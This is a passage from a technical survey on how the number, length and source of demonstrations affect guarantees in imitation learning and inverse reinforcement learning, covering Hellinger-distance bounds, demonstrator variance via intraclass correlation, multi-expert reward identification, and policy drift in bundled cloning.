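$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2.$$

The remaining step is to bound this distance. The learner minimises the log loss over all recorded decisions. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so this is maximum likelihood for whole trajectories. The proof of the likelihood lemma from *FLAMBE* also works if each trajectory is one response, and it gives $D_H^2\le2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$. Foster and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in reward is at most

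$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

With two candidate policies and 1,000 drives, this is 3.5% of $R$ at 95% confidence, however long the drives are. The steps within a drive can depend on each other in any way, as in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

The bound can still depend on length through $R$ and $\Pi$. If rewards can be as high as 1 per step, the bound grows in proportion to $T$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can ask the demonstrator for advice during its own drives. If the learner allows a separate rule for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ as well. The guarantee is independent of length only when the same parameters govern the whole trajectory.

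A loss that counts mistakes can also have this property. If every candidate is deterministic and one matches the demonstrator exactly, choosing a policy that makes no mistakes on the data gives a bound of the same order. Foster and colleagues prefer log loss because it tolerates imperfect optimisation better. An optimisation error of $\varepsilon$ adds up to order $RT\varepsilon$ to the bound when the learner counts mistakes, but only order $R\varepsilon$ under log loss. Part of this difference arises because they measure the first $\varepsilon$ per step and the second per trajectory.

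For demonstrators who choose at random, the bound on the shortfall is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{R\log m\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the variance of the total reward that comes from the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the two-lane driver earns 1 for each step in the right lane and drives for 200 steps. Then $\sigma^2$ is 880, the contribution of the driver's choices in the earlier calculation, and $\sigma$ is about 30, compared with $R=200$.

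For this driver, $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $T$ once the drives are long, so the first term per step falls like $1/\sqrt{mT}$ and longer drives help. For a driver who picks a lane with the first decision and stays in it, $\sigma^2\approx T^2/4$, and the first term per step falls only like $1/\sqrt m$. The second term per step doesn't fall with length for either driver, so if the number of drives is fixed, making them longer eventually stops improving the per-step bound.

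### Experiments with drives, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with trained neural networks as demonstrators. The learner started from random weights but had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. In two of the tasks, they varied the demonstration length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the demonstrator's total reward the same.

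In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the shortfall in reward for a given number of demonstrations was largely independent of their length. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall fell somewhat as the demonstrations became longer. This is consistent with the bound, which only limits the worst case. Datasets of 500-step demonstrations contained ten times as many decisions as those of 50-step demonstrations, and some of the extra decisions may have been useful because the states were more varied.

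These results do not show that ten times as much data per demonstration is useless in Walker2d, because the learner trained on 500-step demonstrations also had to walk for 500 steps in the test. As in the regression example, a fair comparison of two ways to use a budget would train a learner on each length and test both learners on the same length.

The language experiment gave a different result. A small six-layer GPT-2 had to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. With the number of demonstrations fixed, performance worsened as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since keeping track of more open brackets requires a more complicated policy. In support, they found that a measure of the demonstrator network's complexity, based on the size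 of its weights, also rose with length. A driving game with obstacles showed a milder version of both effects.

With 500 Walker2d demonstrations of 500 steps each, they also tracked the Hellinger distance during training. It predicted the learner's reward well, whether the learner minimised log loss or squared error in the actions. Squared error on held-out data predicted reward less well, because policies with nearly the same error earned quite different rewards.

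### Noise, rare states and totals

Tu and colleagues find an error that falls with $T$, while Foster and colleagues describe one that does not necessarily fall. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of data and different errors.

One difference is that every response in the regression problem contains fresh noise, so a second response to the same input is useful. A deterministic driver takes the same action on every visit to a state, so repeat visits add no information and longer trajectories help only by reaching new states.

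Rare states are the other main difference. In the dispatcher example, 99% of drives contain no information about behaviour in town. The original small-ball condition excludes this case, and the weaker version holds only with a right-hand side of at least 0.99. Such poor constants are unavoidable, since a learner needs 299 drives for a 95% chance of seeing the town once or more. The regression rate starts at $m\approx n$ because it assumes fixed small-ball constants.

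The results also look more alike when both errors are summed over a trajectory. Tu and colleagues' error of $n/(mT)$ per step becomes $n/m$ over $T$ steps. The Hellinger bound is $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, and $\log|\Pi|$ is roughly proportional to $n$ for a class with $n$ parameters. Both totals depend on the number of trajectories $m$ but not on their length $T$.

### The same choice for a reward learner

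For a linear reward, the best way to divide the budget depends on which quantity the learner estimates. Suppose the two-lane driver starts each drive in a random lane and the budget is again 10,000 steps. If the learner estimates the share of time in the right lane, the variance formula gives an effective sample size of 1,374 for 1,000 short drives and 531 for ten long ones. Short drives are better for this quantity because the starting lane is drawn anew for each drive.

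Long drives are better for estimating the reward weight on the right lane. The standard errors below are for the min-max method, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood when only the driver's choices are random. They come from the same large-sample calculation as before and are in units of $\beta$, the weight of the randomness bonus.

| Quantity | 1,000 drives of 10 steps | 10 drives of 1,000 steps |
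|---|---|---|
| Weight on staying in lane | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Weight on the right lane | 0.018 | 0.0046 |

A driver with ten steps to go gains little from changing to a preferred lane, so the choice reveals little about the preference. In a long drive, the same choice affects many later steps and so reveals more. How much it reveals depends on how far ahead the driver was planning, which may differ from the length of the recording. If the short recordings are clips from long drives, and the learner models the whole drive, maximum likelihood can recover the lane weight about as precisely from the clips as from full recordings.

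The regression theorem doesn't directly cover either estimate. The error in a feature average comes from sampling the states, while in the regression problem only the responses are noisy. Maximum likelihood is closer to the regression problem because it treats the states as given and the actions as noisy responses, but its loss is not squared error.

Foster and colleagues' theorem is easier to apply to reward learning. The learner can take $\Pi$ to be the set of policies that the candidate rewards induce and choose the reward whose policy has the lowest log loss. For the earlier class of $10^{45}$ candidates and a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is in $\Pi$, the bound at 95% confidence is about $860R/m$. With 10,000 drives, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 8.6% of $R$, however long the drives are.

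This guarantee covers the demonstrator's true reward, even if the learner has picked a different one that leads to similar behaviour. It applies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Reusing the reward elsewhere requires demonstrations that cover the relevant states.

### The length needed to reach a state

In Lazzati and Metelli's method, the set of compatible rewards depends on the demonstrator's behaviour in every state the demonstrator can reach from the start. If the data don't cover one of these states, the learner loses the constraints that behaviour there would impose, and the estimated set contains rewards that are incompatible with the demonstrator's behaviour.

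As before, $m$ independent trajectories all miss a particular state with probability $(1-p)^m$, where $p$ is the chance that one trajectory visits it. How much a longer trajectory increases $p$ depends on the process. If each step were an independent draw that hits the state with probability $q$, then

$$1-p=(1-q)^T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad(1-p)^m=(1-q)^{mT},$$

and only the total number of steps would matter. If the first step decides everything, as with the dispatcher, $p=q$ for every length, and only the number of trajectories counts.

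Most driving conditions lie between these extremes. In the earlier example, each rare condition, such as fog, made up 0.5% of driving, and conditions were redrawn with probability 0.01 at each step. A drive of $T$ steps misses the fog with probability

$$1-p=0.995\times(1-0.01\times0.005)^{T-1}.$$

With a budget of 10,000 steps, the chance of recording no fog is 58% for ten drives of 1,000 steps, 37% for 100 drives of 100 steps, and 0.4% for 1,000 drives of ten steps. Many short drives are more likely to include fog because each one begins with a new draw of the conditions. This benefit disappears if all 1,000 drives take place on the same clear afternoon.

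Short recordings miss the important state if it comes too late. The driver in the earlier example needs 40 steps to park, so a ten-step recording that begins on the road never shows the parked car. Its $p$ is therefore 0, and no number of such recordings would help. Ten recordings of 1,000 steps would show the whole manoeuvre ten times, but most of their steps would show a stationary car. With recordings of about 50 steps, the same 10,000 steps would cover 200 complete manoeuvres.

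## Many demonstrations from one or a few demonstrators

Ten thousand drives by one driver can satisfy the independence condition in Foster and colleagues' bound, but they may provide only as much evidence about drivers in general as a few independent drives would.

### Independent given the driver

Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of time that driver $i$ spends in the right lane during trajectory $j$. The two-level model splits it into three parts:

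$$y_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the population average, $b_i$ is driver $i$'s habitual deviation from it, and $e_{ij}$ varies from one drive to the next. The $b_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are all independent with mean zero, and their variances are $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$, respectively.

Driver $i$'s trajectories are independent given $b_i$, because only the $e_{ij}$ still vary. If $b_i$ is unknown, two trajectories by the same driver have covariance $\sigma_b^2$. A drive with a lot of right-lane time suggests that $b_i$ is high, which raises the forecast for that driver's next drive.

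With $m$ trajectories from each of $K$ drivers, one driver's average has variance $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m$. The drivers are independent of each other, so the overall average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}.$$

Further recording of the same drivers shrinks only the second term. For predicting future drives by these same $K$ people, the first term disappears.

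The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance $\sigma^2=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$ that comes from differences between drivers, $\rho=\sigma_b^2/\sigma^2$. Substituting $\sigma_b^2=\rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_w^2=(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\big[m\rho+1-\rho\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The average of $Km$ independent trajectories, each from a different driver, would have variance $\sigma^2/(Km)$. The factor $[1+(m-1)\rho]$, called the design effect, is therefore how much reusing drivers inflates the variance. The effective number of trajectories is $Km/[1+(m-1)\rho]$, which approaches $K/\rho$ as $m$ grows.

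### Five drivers with twenty drives each

For $K=5$, $m=20$ and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is 6.7, so the 100 trajectories are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. More driving by the same five people cannot raise this effective number above $5/0.3\approx16.7$.

| Drivers | Trajectories each | Total | Effective number at $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16.6 |
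| 6 | 12 | 72 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Six drivers with 12 drives each are already worth slightly more than unlimited driving by five.

In the two-lane example, the right-lane share over 200 steps has variance 0.0226 across drives by the same driver. An intraclass correlation of 0.3 then means that drivers' usual shares have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With five drivers and 20 drives each, the standard error of the population average is 0.047, whereas treating the 100 drives as independent would give 0.018.

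*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) contains a generalisation bound with the same structure, for rewards learned from people's ratings instead of demonstrations. With a fixed number of raters, the error bound levels off at a positive constant as each rater supplies more examples. For a fixed total number of examples, the bound is smallest when every example comes from a newly drawn rater.

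That advice leaves out the cost of recruiting drivers. If recruiting a driver costs as much as recording $c$ trajectories, the variance for a given budget is smallest with about $m=\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ trajectories per driver. For $c=20$ and $\rho=0.3$, this is about seven.

The same split applies to reward weights. With repeated drivers, the expected squared error $d_\star/n$ in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof becomes

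$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_bH_\star^{-1})}{K}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_wH_\star^{-1})}{Km},$$

where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the drivers' own mean feature returns and $\Sigma_w$ is the average covariance within a driver. The proof still works if each driver's averaged feature return counts as one draw, but then the number of drivers, not the number of drives, has to satisfy the burn-in condition. The resulting weights are the best single fit to the population's average behaviour, and they may describe no individual driver.

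### What one demonstrator leaves open

With $K=1$, the spread between drives gives an estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ but no information about $\sigma_b^2$. Suppose we have recorded one driver for so long that we know their right-lane share is exactly 60%. Every driver in the population might have this share. Or only 6% of drivers might have it, in which case the population average is 3.6% if the rest never use the right lane and 97.6% if they never leave it.

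A method with 95% confidence must cover the true average in at least 95% of draws, whatever the population. In both mixed populations, 6% of draws produce a 60% driver, so a method that missed the true average for every such driver would be wrong in more than 5% of draws. Its interval for a 60% driver therefore has to stretch from 3.6% to 97.6%.

Only an outside assumption can narrow this. If we knew that $\sigma_b$ is at most 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality would limit the error to 0.45 at 95% confidence. If the $b_i$ were also normally distributed, the limit would be 0.20. Evidence for either assumption would have to come from other drivers.

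Two drivers are enough to estimate the variance between people, but only very poorly. For normally distributed driver averages, the standard 95% interval extends 12.7 estimated standard errors on either side of the mean with two drivers, 2.8 with five and 2.1 with twenty. The intraclass correlation is just as hard to estimate precisely. If five drivers with 20 drives each yield an estimate of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.80, and the effective number of trajectories could be anywhere from 6 to 34.

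If all five drivers went to the same driving school, the same problem arises for schools, because data from one school cannot be used to estimate the variance between schools.

### Resampling whole demonstrators

Many reward learners have no simple variance formula. Resampling by demonstrator, also called the cluster bootstrap, estimates their uncertainty by simulation:

1. Draw $K$ demonstrators from the $K$ in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
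2. Keep all the trajectories of each demonstrator drawn and learn the reward again.
3. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the learned rewards as the estimate of uncertainty.

Resampling single trajectories would include all five drivers in almost every resample and miss most of the variance between drivers. In the two-lane example, it would give a standard error of about 0.017 instead of 0.047.

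The method works poorly when $K$ is small. For an average, the variance it estimates is, in expectation, only $(K-1)/K$ of the true variance, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. With normally distributed driver averages, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 93% of the time for 20 demonstrators, 85% for five and 60% for two. With one demonstrator, every resample is identical to the original data, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For a single average, the larger multipliers above correct the coverage if the driver averages are roughly normal.

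Resampling also can't produce behaviour that nobody in the dataset showed. If one driver in ten overtakes on the right, a random sample of five drivers has a 59% chance of including none who do, and then no resample of their data will include it either.

### One reward from several demonstrators

Most research on multi-demonstrator reward learning is about recovering a reward from a fixed set of demonstrators. The four methods below assume that one true reward applies to all the demonstrators, and use the differences between them to narrow that reward down. Their guarantees don't extend to new people, so they have no term like $\sigma_b^2/K$.

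Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove most of the freedom that a single demonstrator leaves in the value function. They use two experts who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. Equating the formulas for the two experts' compatible rewards, with their value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the unknowns, gives, for every state and action,

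$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')\mid s,a]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')\mid s,a]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, these are $SA$ equations in $2S$ unknowns. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2S-1$.

Two drivers on a two-lane road who can stay in their lane or change at will meet this condition if they have the same tastes but one plans further ahead. Twenty drivers with the same reward, road and discount factor would all have the same policy, so the other nineteen would add nothing to the first. More experts also don't help with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does. Drivers may enjoy sunshine, but their driving never reveals this preference because they can't influence the weather.

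The assumption of a shared reward is not always testable. In the two-lane case, the equations have a solution whenever the sum of the log-odds of staying over the two lanes is the same for both drivers. Any two drivers who value staying equally meet this condition, even if one likes the right lane and the other dislikes it. The learner would then attribute their difference in taste to the difference in planning, and infer a reward that neither driver has.

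Rolland and colleagues assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies, so their guarantee does not cover finite samples. Their numerical experiments agreed with the theory.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose performance falls short by at most a known amount $\xi_i$ in every state. Suppose a professional driver always turns right at a junction, an amateur always turns left, and they drive identically afterwards. The professional's behaviour shows only that turning right is at least as good as turning left. If the amateur is known to be at most 0.1 worse, turning right can be at most 0.1 better. A sub-optimal expert rules out no further reward functions if they behave exactly like the professional or if their $\xi_i$ is very large.

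Poiani and colleagues' guarantee covers the estimated set of compatible rewards. The data come from simulator queries, as in Metelli and colleagues' work, but each query returns a fresh action from every expert. The extra experts make the set smaller, but Poiani and colleagues prove that this smaller set is statistically harder to estimate than the set for a single expert. Sampling all states and actions equally often is close to the best possible strategy if the other experts perform nearly as well as the optimal one.

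Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. For each demonstrator $k$, the learner keeps every reward under which that demonstrator is at most $\varepsilon^k$ worse than optimal, and then takes the rewards that survive for all demonstrators. Let $d^k$ be demonstrator $k$'s occupancy, the discounted share of time spent in each state-action pair, and $d^\star$ the optimal policy's. For rewards scaled to sum to 1, the optimal policy's shortfall under any surviving reward is at most

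$$\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^\star\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where the minimum runs over all weighted averages of the pairs $(d^k,\varepsilon^k)$. This bound is small if some mixture of demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their declared limits are tight. A second theorem allows every demonstrator to be poor. It requires that for each badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out.

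Both theorems assume exact occupancies and depend on the declared limits. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, the procedure can discard the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as tuning parameters.

In their grid-world experiment, 20 portals offered shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five.

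Each grid-world demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, so adding demonstrators also increased the data, from 100 trajectories to 2,000. The standard method's results stayed flat, which suggests that more data alone wasn't enough, at least for that method. The experiment also gave each demonstrator a different portal. If 20 demonstrators each knew one portal picked at random, they would cover only about 13 of the 20 portals on average, so how the demonstrators were sampled would matter again.

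*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) comes closest to the two-level model. Its method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ acts on reward weights $\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true reward and $\epsilon_i$ is a personal bias. Another parameter, $\beta_i$, describes how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. Each trajectory is labeled with its demonstrator, and IRLEED fits all the parameters by maximum likelihood.

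Only the sum $\theta+\epsilon_i$ affects behaviour. Adding a vector to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a bias common to all demonstrators cannot be distinguished from part of the true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore give no guarantee of recovering $\theta$. Their neural-network version penalises large biases. With equal $\beta_i$, a squared penalty on the $\epsilon_i$ favours the average of the individual weights as the estimate of $\theta$. Even if the learner knew each person's weights exactly, that average would have variance $\sigma_b^2/K$ as an estimate of the population mean.

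Their grid-world simulations did sample the demonstrators, drawing five biases independently around zero and recording 40 trajectories from each demonstrator. Biases drawn this way tend to cancel out, which is the easy case for IRLEED. Its policies scored 30.3% better on average than those from standard maximum-entropy IRL. On two Atari games, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the same underlying algorithm without the demonstrator terms. The Atari data combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of human players, and the method treated all the human players as one demonstrator.

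### Experiments that vary the number of people

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer et al., 2026) varied the number of demonstrators while keeping the total recording time fixed. People wearing camera glasses folded T-shirts or placed cups on saucers, and a neural network learned to predict their hand movements by behaviour cloning, without inferring a reward. In one scene, two hours of training data came from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, so each person's contribution ranged from 120 minutes down to 7.5. The test data came from someone not in the training set.

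For folding, the prediction error fell with every increase in the number of people. For the cup task, it changed unevenly at first and improved at the larger numbers. The single-scene test used 7.5 minutes of data from one held-out person, so $K=1$ for new people. A second experiment, with several held-out people and eight scenes, compared 4, 8 and 12 demonstrators with a nominal eight hours of data. The error fell clearly for both tasks as the number of demonstrators rose. According to the paper's breakdown, the 12 demonstrators supplied only six hours, which makes their advantage more convincing.

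In tests that also used new scenes, four hours of training data from eight demonstrators worked better than four hours from four demonstrators for folding, but slightly worse for the cup task. Punamiya and colleagues suggest that the extra variation between people may do more harm than good on a task as constrained as the cup task.

The two-level model implies a limit to such gains. If the prediction for a new person is the average of $K$ others, the expected squared error due to differences between people is $\sigma_b^2(1+1/K)$. Going from 1 to 16 people cuts this by 47%, but the $\sigma_b^2$ from the new person's own deviation remains. A network that infers the person's style from the camera images could do better.

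Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily make a robot more successful. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large first-person video dataset, cites an earlier result from robomimic, a set of robot tasks with recorded human demonstrations. A robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators succeeded less often than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator. The six operators also differed in skill, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of operators.

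Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using robomimic's simulated robot arm, which has to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. They trained cloned policies on 40 demonstrations, either all from one operator or split between two operators of the same skill group. For the two experienced operators, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high with a single operator (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). For the two inexperienced operators, the ratio was 1.4 (0.98 to 2.0).

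Mixing skill levels also made the demonstrations less useful. A dataset from the inexperienced pair had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced pair to reach the same success rate. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a half-and-half dataset would need to be 1.22 times as large, but it had to be 1.37 times as large. Guo and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the slower operators' longer recordings dominate training, because the mixture still needed more data than expected when all demonstrations were sampled equally often.

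The amount of data needed also depended on who the operators were. With 100 demonstrations from one experienced and one inexperienced operator, one pairing needed about 30% more data than predicted and another needed about 15% less.

These results are compatible with the improvement in *EgoVerse* because predicting a new person's movements requires data on how people vary, while a robot placing a nut needs only one reliable way of doing it. Guo and colleagues' intervals also describe repeated training runs on the same four operators. Their study has only $K=2$ for conclusions about experienced operators in general, however many policies they train.

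## When the demonstrator or the population changes

Recording more drivers gives a more precise estimate of the population's habits, but only as they were at the time of recording. A driver may still be learning or may come to want something different, and the mix of drivers in the population may change from year to year.

### How far back to look

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require identical distributions, so the average of $B$ independent drives still lies close to the average of their $B$ means when the demonstrator or the population changes. But the average of those means may no longer be the quantity of interest.

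Suppose the two-lane driver's usual share of right-lane time rises by $\Delta=0.002$ with every drive, or about 20 percentage points over 100 drives, and we want the share at the time of the latest one. The average of the last $B$ drives has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}+\Big(\frac{\Delta(B-1)}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2=0.0226$ is the variance between 200-step drives. Older drives reduce the first term, which is variance, and increase the second, which is squared bias. The latest drive alone gives a typical error of 0.150, the last 23 drives give 0.038, and all 100 give 0.100.

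With the best window, the error is roughly proportional to $(\sigma^2\Delta)^{1/3}$, so the drift must be one-eighth as fast to halve the error. Recording more drives per month helps because the driver then changes less from one drive to the next. Recording for more years doesn't help, because the extra drives fall outside the window.

Bounds for learned rules have the same two parts. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of trajectory $i$, $Q$ the distribution the learner cares about, and $R_P(f)$ the expected loss of candidate $f$ under $P$. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference they make to any candidate's loss:

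$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\max_f\big|R_P(f)-R_Q(f)\big|.$$

For $M$ candidates, losses between 0 and 1, and $\ell_i(f)$ for the loss on trajectory $i$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all candidates at once,

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\ell_i(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2B}}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\mathrm{disc}(P_i,Q).$$

Changes that affect no candidate's loss, such as a driver's new taste in radio stations, don't affect the discrepancy. The learner can't estimate the discrepancy from past data alone, so it needs either some data from $Q$ or a limit on how fast behaviour can change.

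### Bundle behaviour cloning

Sivakumar and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that updates its policy after every trajectory. Each policy then produces only one trajectory, which is little to learn from, so they group $B$ consecutive trajectories into a bundle and clone a single policy from it. They assume that consecutive policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation in every state. If $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^1$ the first policy in the bundle, their theorem gives, with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2$,

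$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi^1}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^1)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT}+2\varepsilon^2(B-1)^2.$$

The middle term is the statistical error, which shrinks as the bundle grows. The last term accounts for the change in the agent's actions within the bundle, and the first term accounts for the resulting change in the states it visits.

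Take $\gamma=0.9$, trajectories of $T=100$ steps and $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)=10$. The corresponding bound for one trajectory is 0.2.

| Bundle size | Bound for $\varepsilon=0.001$ | Bound for $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.364 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 1.059 | 0.118 |

At the faster drift, even the best bundle size, 3, gives no better a bound than a single trajectory. At the slower drift, a bundle of 10 cuts the bound to about a third. The proof doubles the statistical term when it splits the error, so a bundle of two can never improve the bound. In this example, bundling helps only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0009, meaning that no action probability changes by more than 0.09 percentage points between trajectories.

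Nearly all of what drift adds to the bound comes from changes in how often states are visited, because the proof allows for the largest possible error in the cloned policy at each state whose share of visits changes. If the theorem averaged the error over the bundle's own states instead, the first term would disappear, and the best bundle for $\varepsilon=0.001$ would contain 47 trajectories, with a bound of 0.013.

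Sivakumar and colleagues also assume that the policies behind a bundle are independent, although the agent computes each policy from experience gathered under earlier ones. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with slow drift. If two policies are independent draws and always lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, neither can vary by more than $2\varepsilon$ from one training run to another. The theorem therefore covers policies that follow an almost fixed schedule, but not a learner whose path depends on chance.

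Azuma's inequality can avoid this problem because the agent still draws each action from its current policy. It would bound the average loss over the policies the agent used, in the states it visited. It would also remove the need for the rewritten likelihood lemma, which the theorem relies on and which fails for single trajectories.

The theorem limits only the error in the policy. To find the reward, Sivakumar and colleagues use the agent's learning rule, which changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

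$$\alpha\,\gamma^t R(s_{t+1})\,\nabla\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)$$

after each step. An observer who knows the learning rate $\alpha$ and the parameters before and after the update can solve for the reward $R(s_{t+1})$. Their method builds on the one that Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli present in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, which also infers a reward from the policies an agent goes through while learning. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, the theory there requires a linear reward, and the experiments assume that the observer knows the policy parameters.

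With cloned policies, this step relies on differences between policies that can be much smaller than the cloning errors. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $B=10$, the true policies of neighbouring bundles differ by at most 0.001, while the theorem allows a typical error of 0.27 in each cloned policy. The measured change in policy could therefore be entirely noise even if the guarantee holds.

The evidence about the reward comes from an experiment in which an agent learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal over 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps. Sivakumar and colleagues divided the trajectories into bundles of 15. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, and the estimates varied most in squares that the agent rarely visited. The theorem doesn't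 explain this success, because with the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, the first drift term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.000018.

They also tried to make the policies more independent by doubling the bundle size and skipping every other state-action pair, which lowered the score to 54.6. Skipping pairs weakens the correlation between neighbouring steps, but each policy is still derived from the one before.

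### What a learner gives away

The way people change as they learn can reveal what they want, but bundling treats this learning as a nuisance. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, illustrate how learning can be informative with two actions, one of which usually yields an apple and the other a banana. If the actions instead had no effect on which fruit appears, an experienced demonstrator would have no reason to favour either, and watching them would reveal nothing about their preference. A beginner wouldn't know this, so after receiving a banana they would tend to repeat the action if they like bananas and switch if they prefer apples. An observer who sees the fruit could then infer which they prefer.

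An observer who watches a demonstrator learn can even distinguish rewards that no number of stationary demonstrations could separate. Giles and Chan built a four-state problem with four different rewards that all lead to the same stationary policy. Observing that policy leaves each reward at its starting probability of 25%. Over 500 trajectories from the less random of two simulated learners, the probability of the true reward approached 100%. The learner's value estimates start at zero and change with the rewards it receives, so rewards that lead to the same final policy produce different behavior during learning.

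In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, a learner revealed more about the reward than a stationary demonstrator when both chose quite randomly, but less when both chose more consistently.

The observer also has to know that the demonstrator is learning. In the same grid, after 181 trajectories, an observer who treated a learner as stationary gave the true reward a probability barely above its starting value of 4%. Treating a stationary demonstrator as a learner was about as harmful. Errors in the details of the learning rule mattered less. For one learner, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of incorrect settings. These results come from simulations with known learning rules and have no error bound, but they support the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them, if the analysis will assume a fixed policy.

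Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove a bound on the reward itself, in a much simpler setting. A demonstrator repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs between 0 and 1. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs, and knows the average payoff of the best option, though not which option it is. For every method of estimating the payoff $\mu_i$ of a worse option, there are problems in which the expected error is at least

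$$\frac1{16}\min\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt{\mathbb E[n_i]}},\,1\Big\},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the demonstrator tries the option.

Some demonstrators reveal enough to match this rate. Suppose the demonstrator makes $T$ choices in all and tries the remaining options in turn. It drops an option once its average payoff after $t$ tries falls $2\sqrt{2\log T/t}$ below the best average. An observer can then estimate how much worse an option is from when it disappears. For $T=10{,}000$ and an option that disappears after 1,000 tries, the gap is about 0.27, with a sampling error of at most about 0.02.

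The choices in this sequence depend heavily on one another, but the payoffs behind them are independent draws, and the number of draws limits the precision of the observer's estimates. A demonstrator who quickly settles on the best option therefore reveals little about the others. Exploration alone isn't enough. If the demonstrator tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one, the timing of the choices doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the observer can't estimate the gaps between the options' payoffs. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues obtain their matching guarantees only for observers who know which learning algorithm the demonstrator uses.

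### A reward that changes

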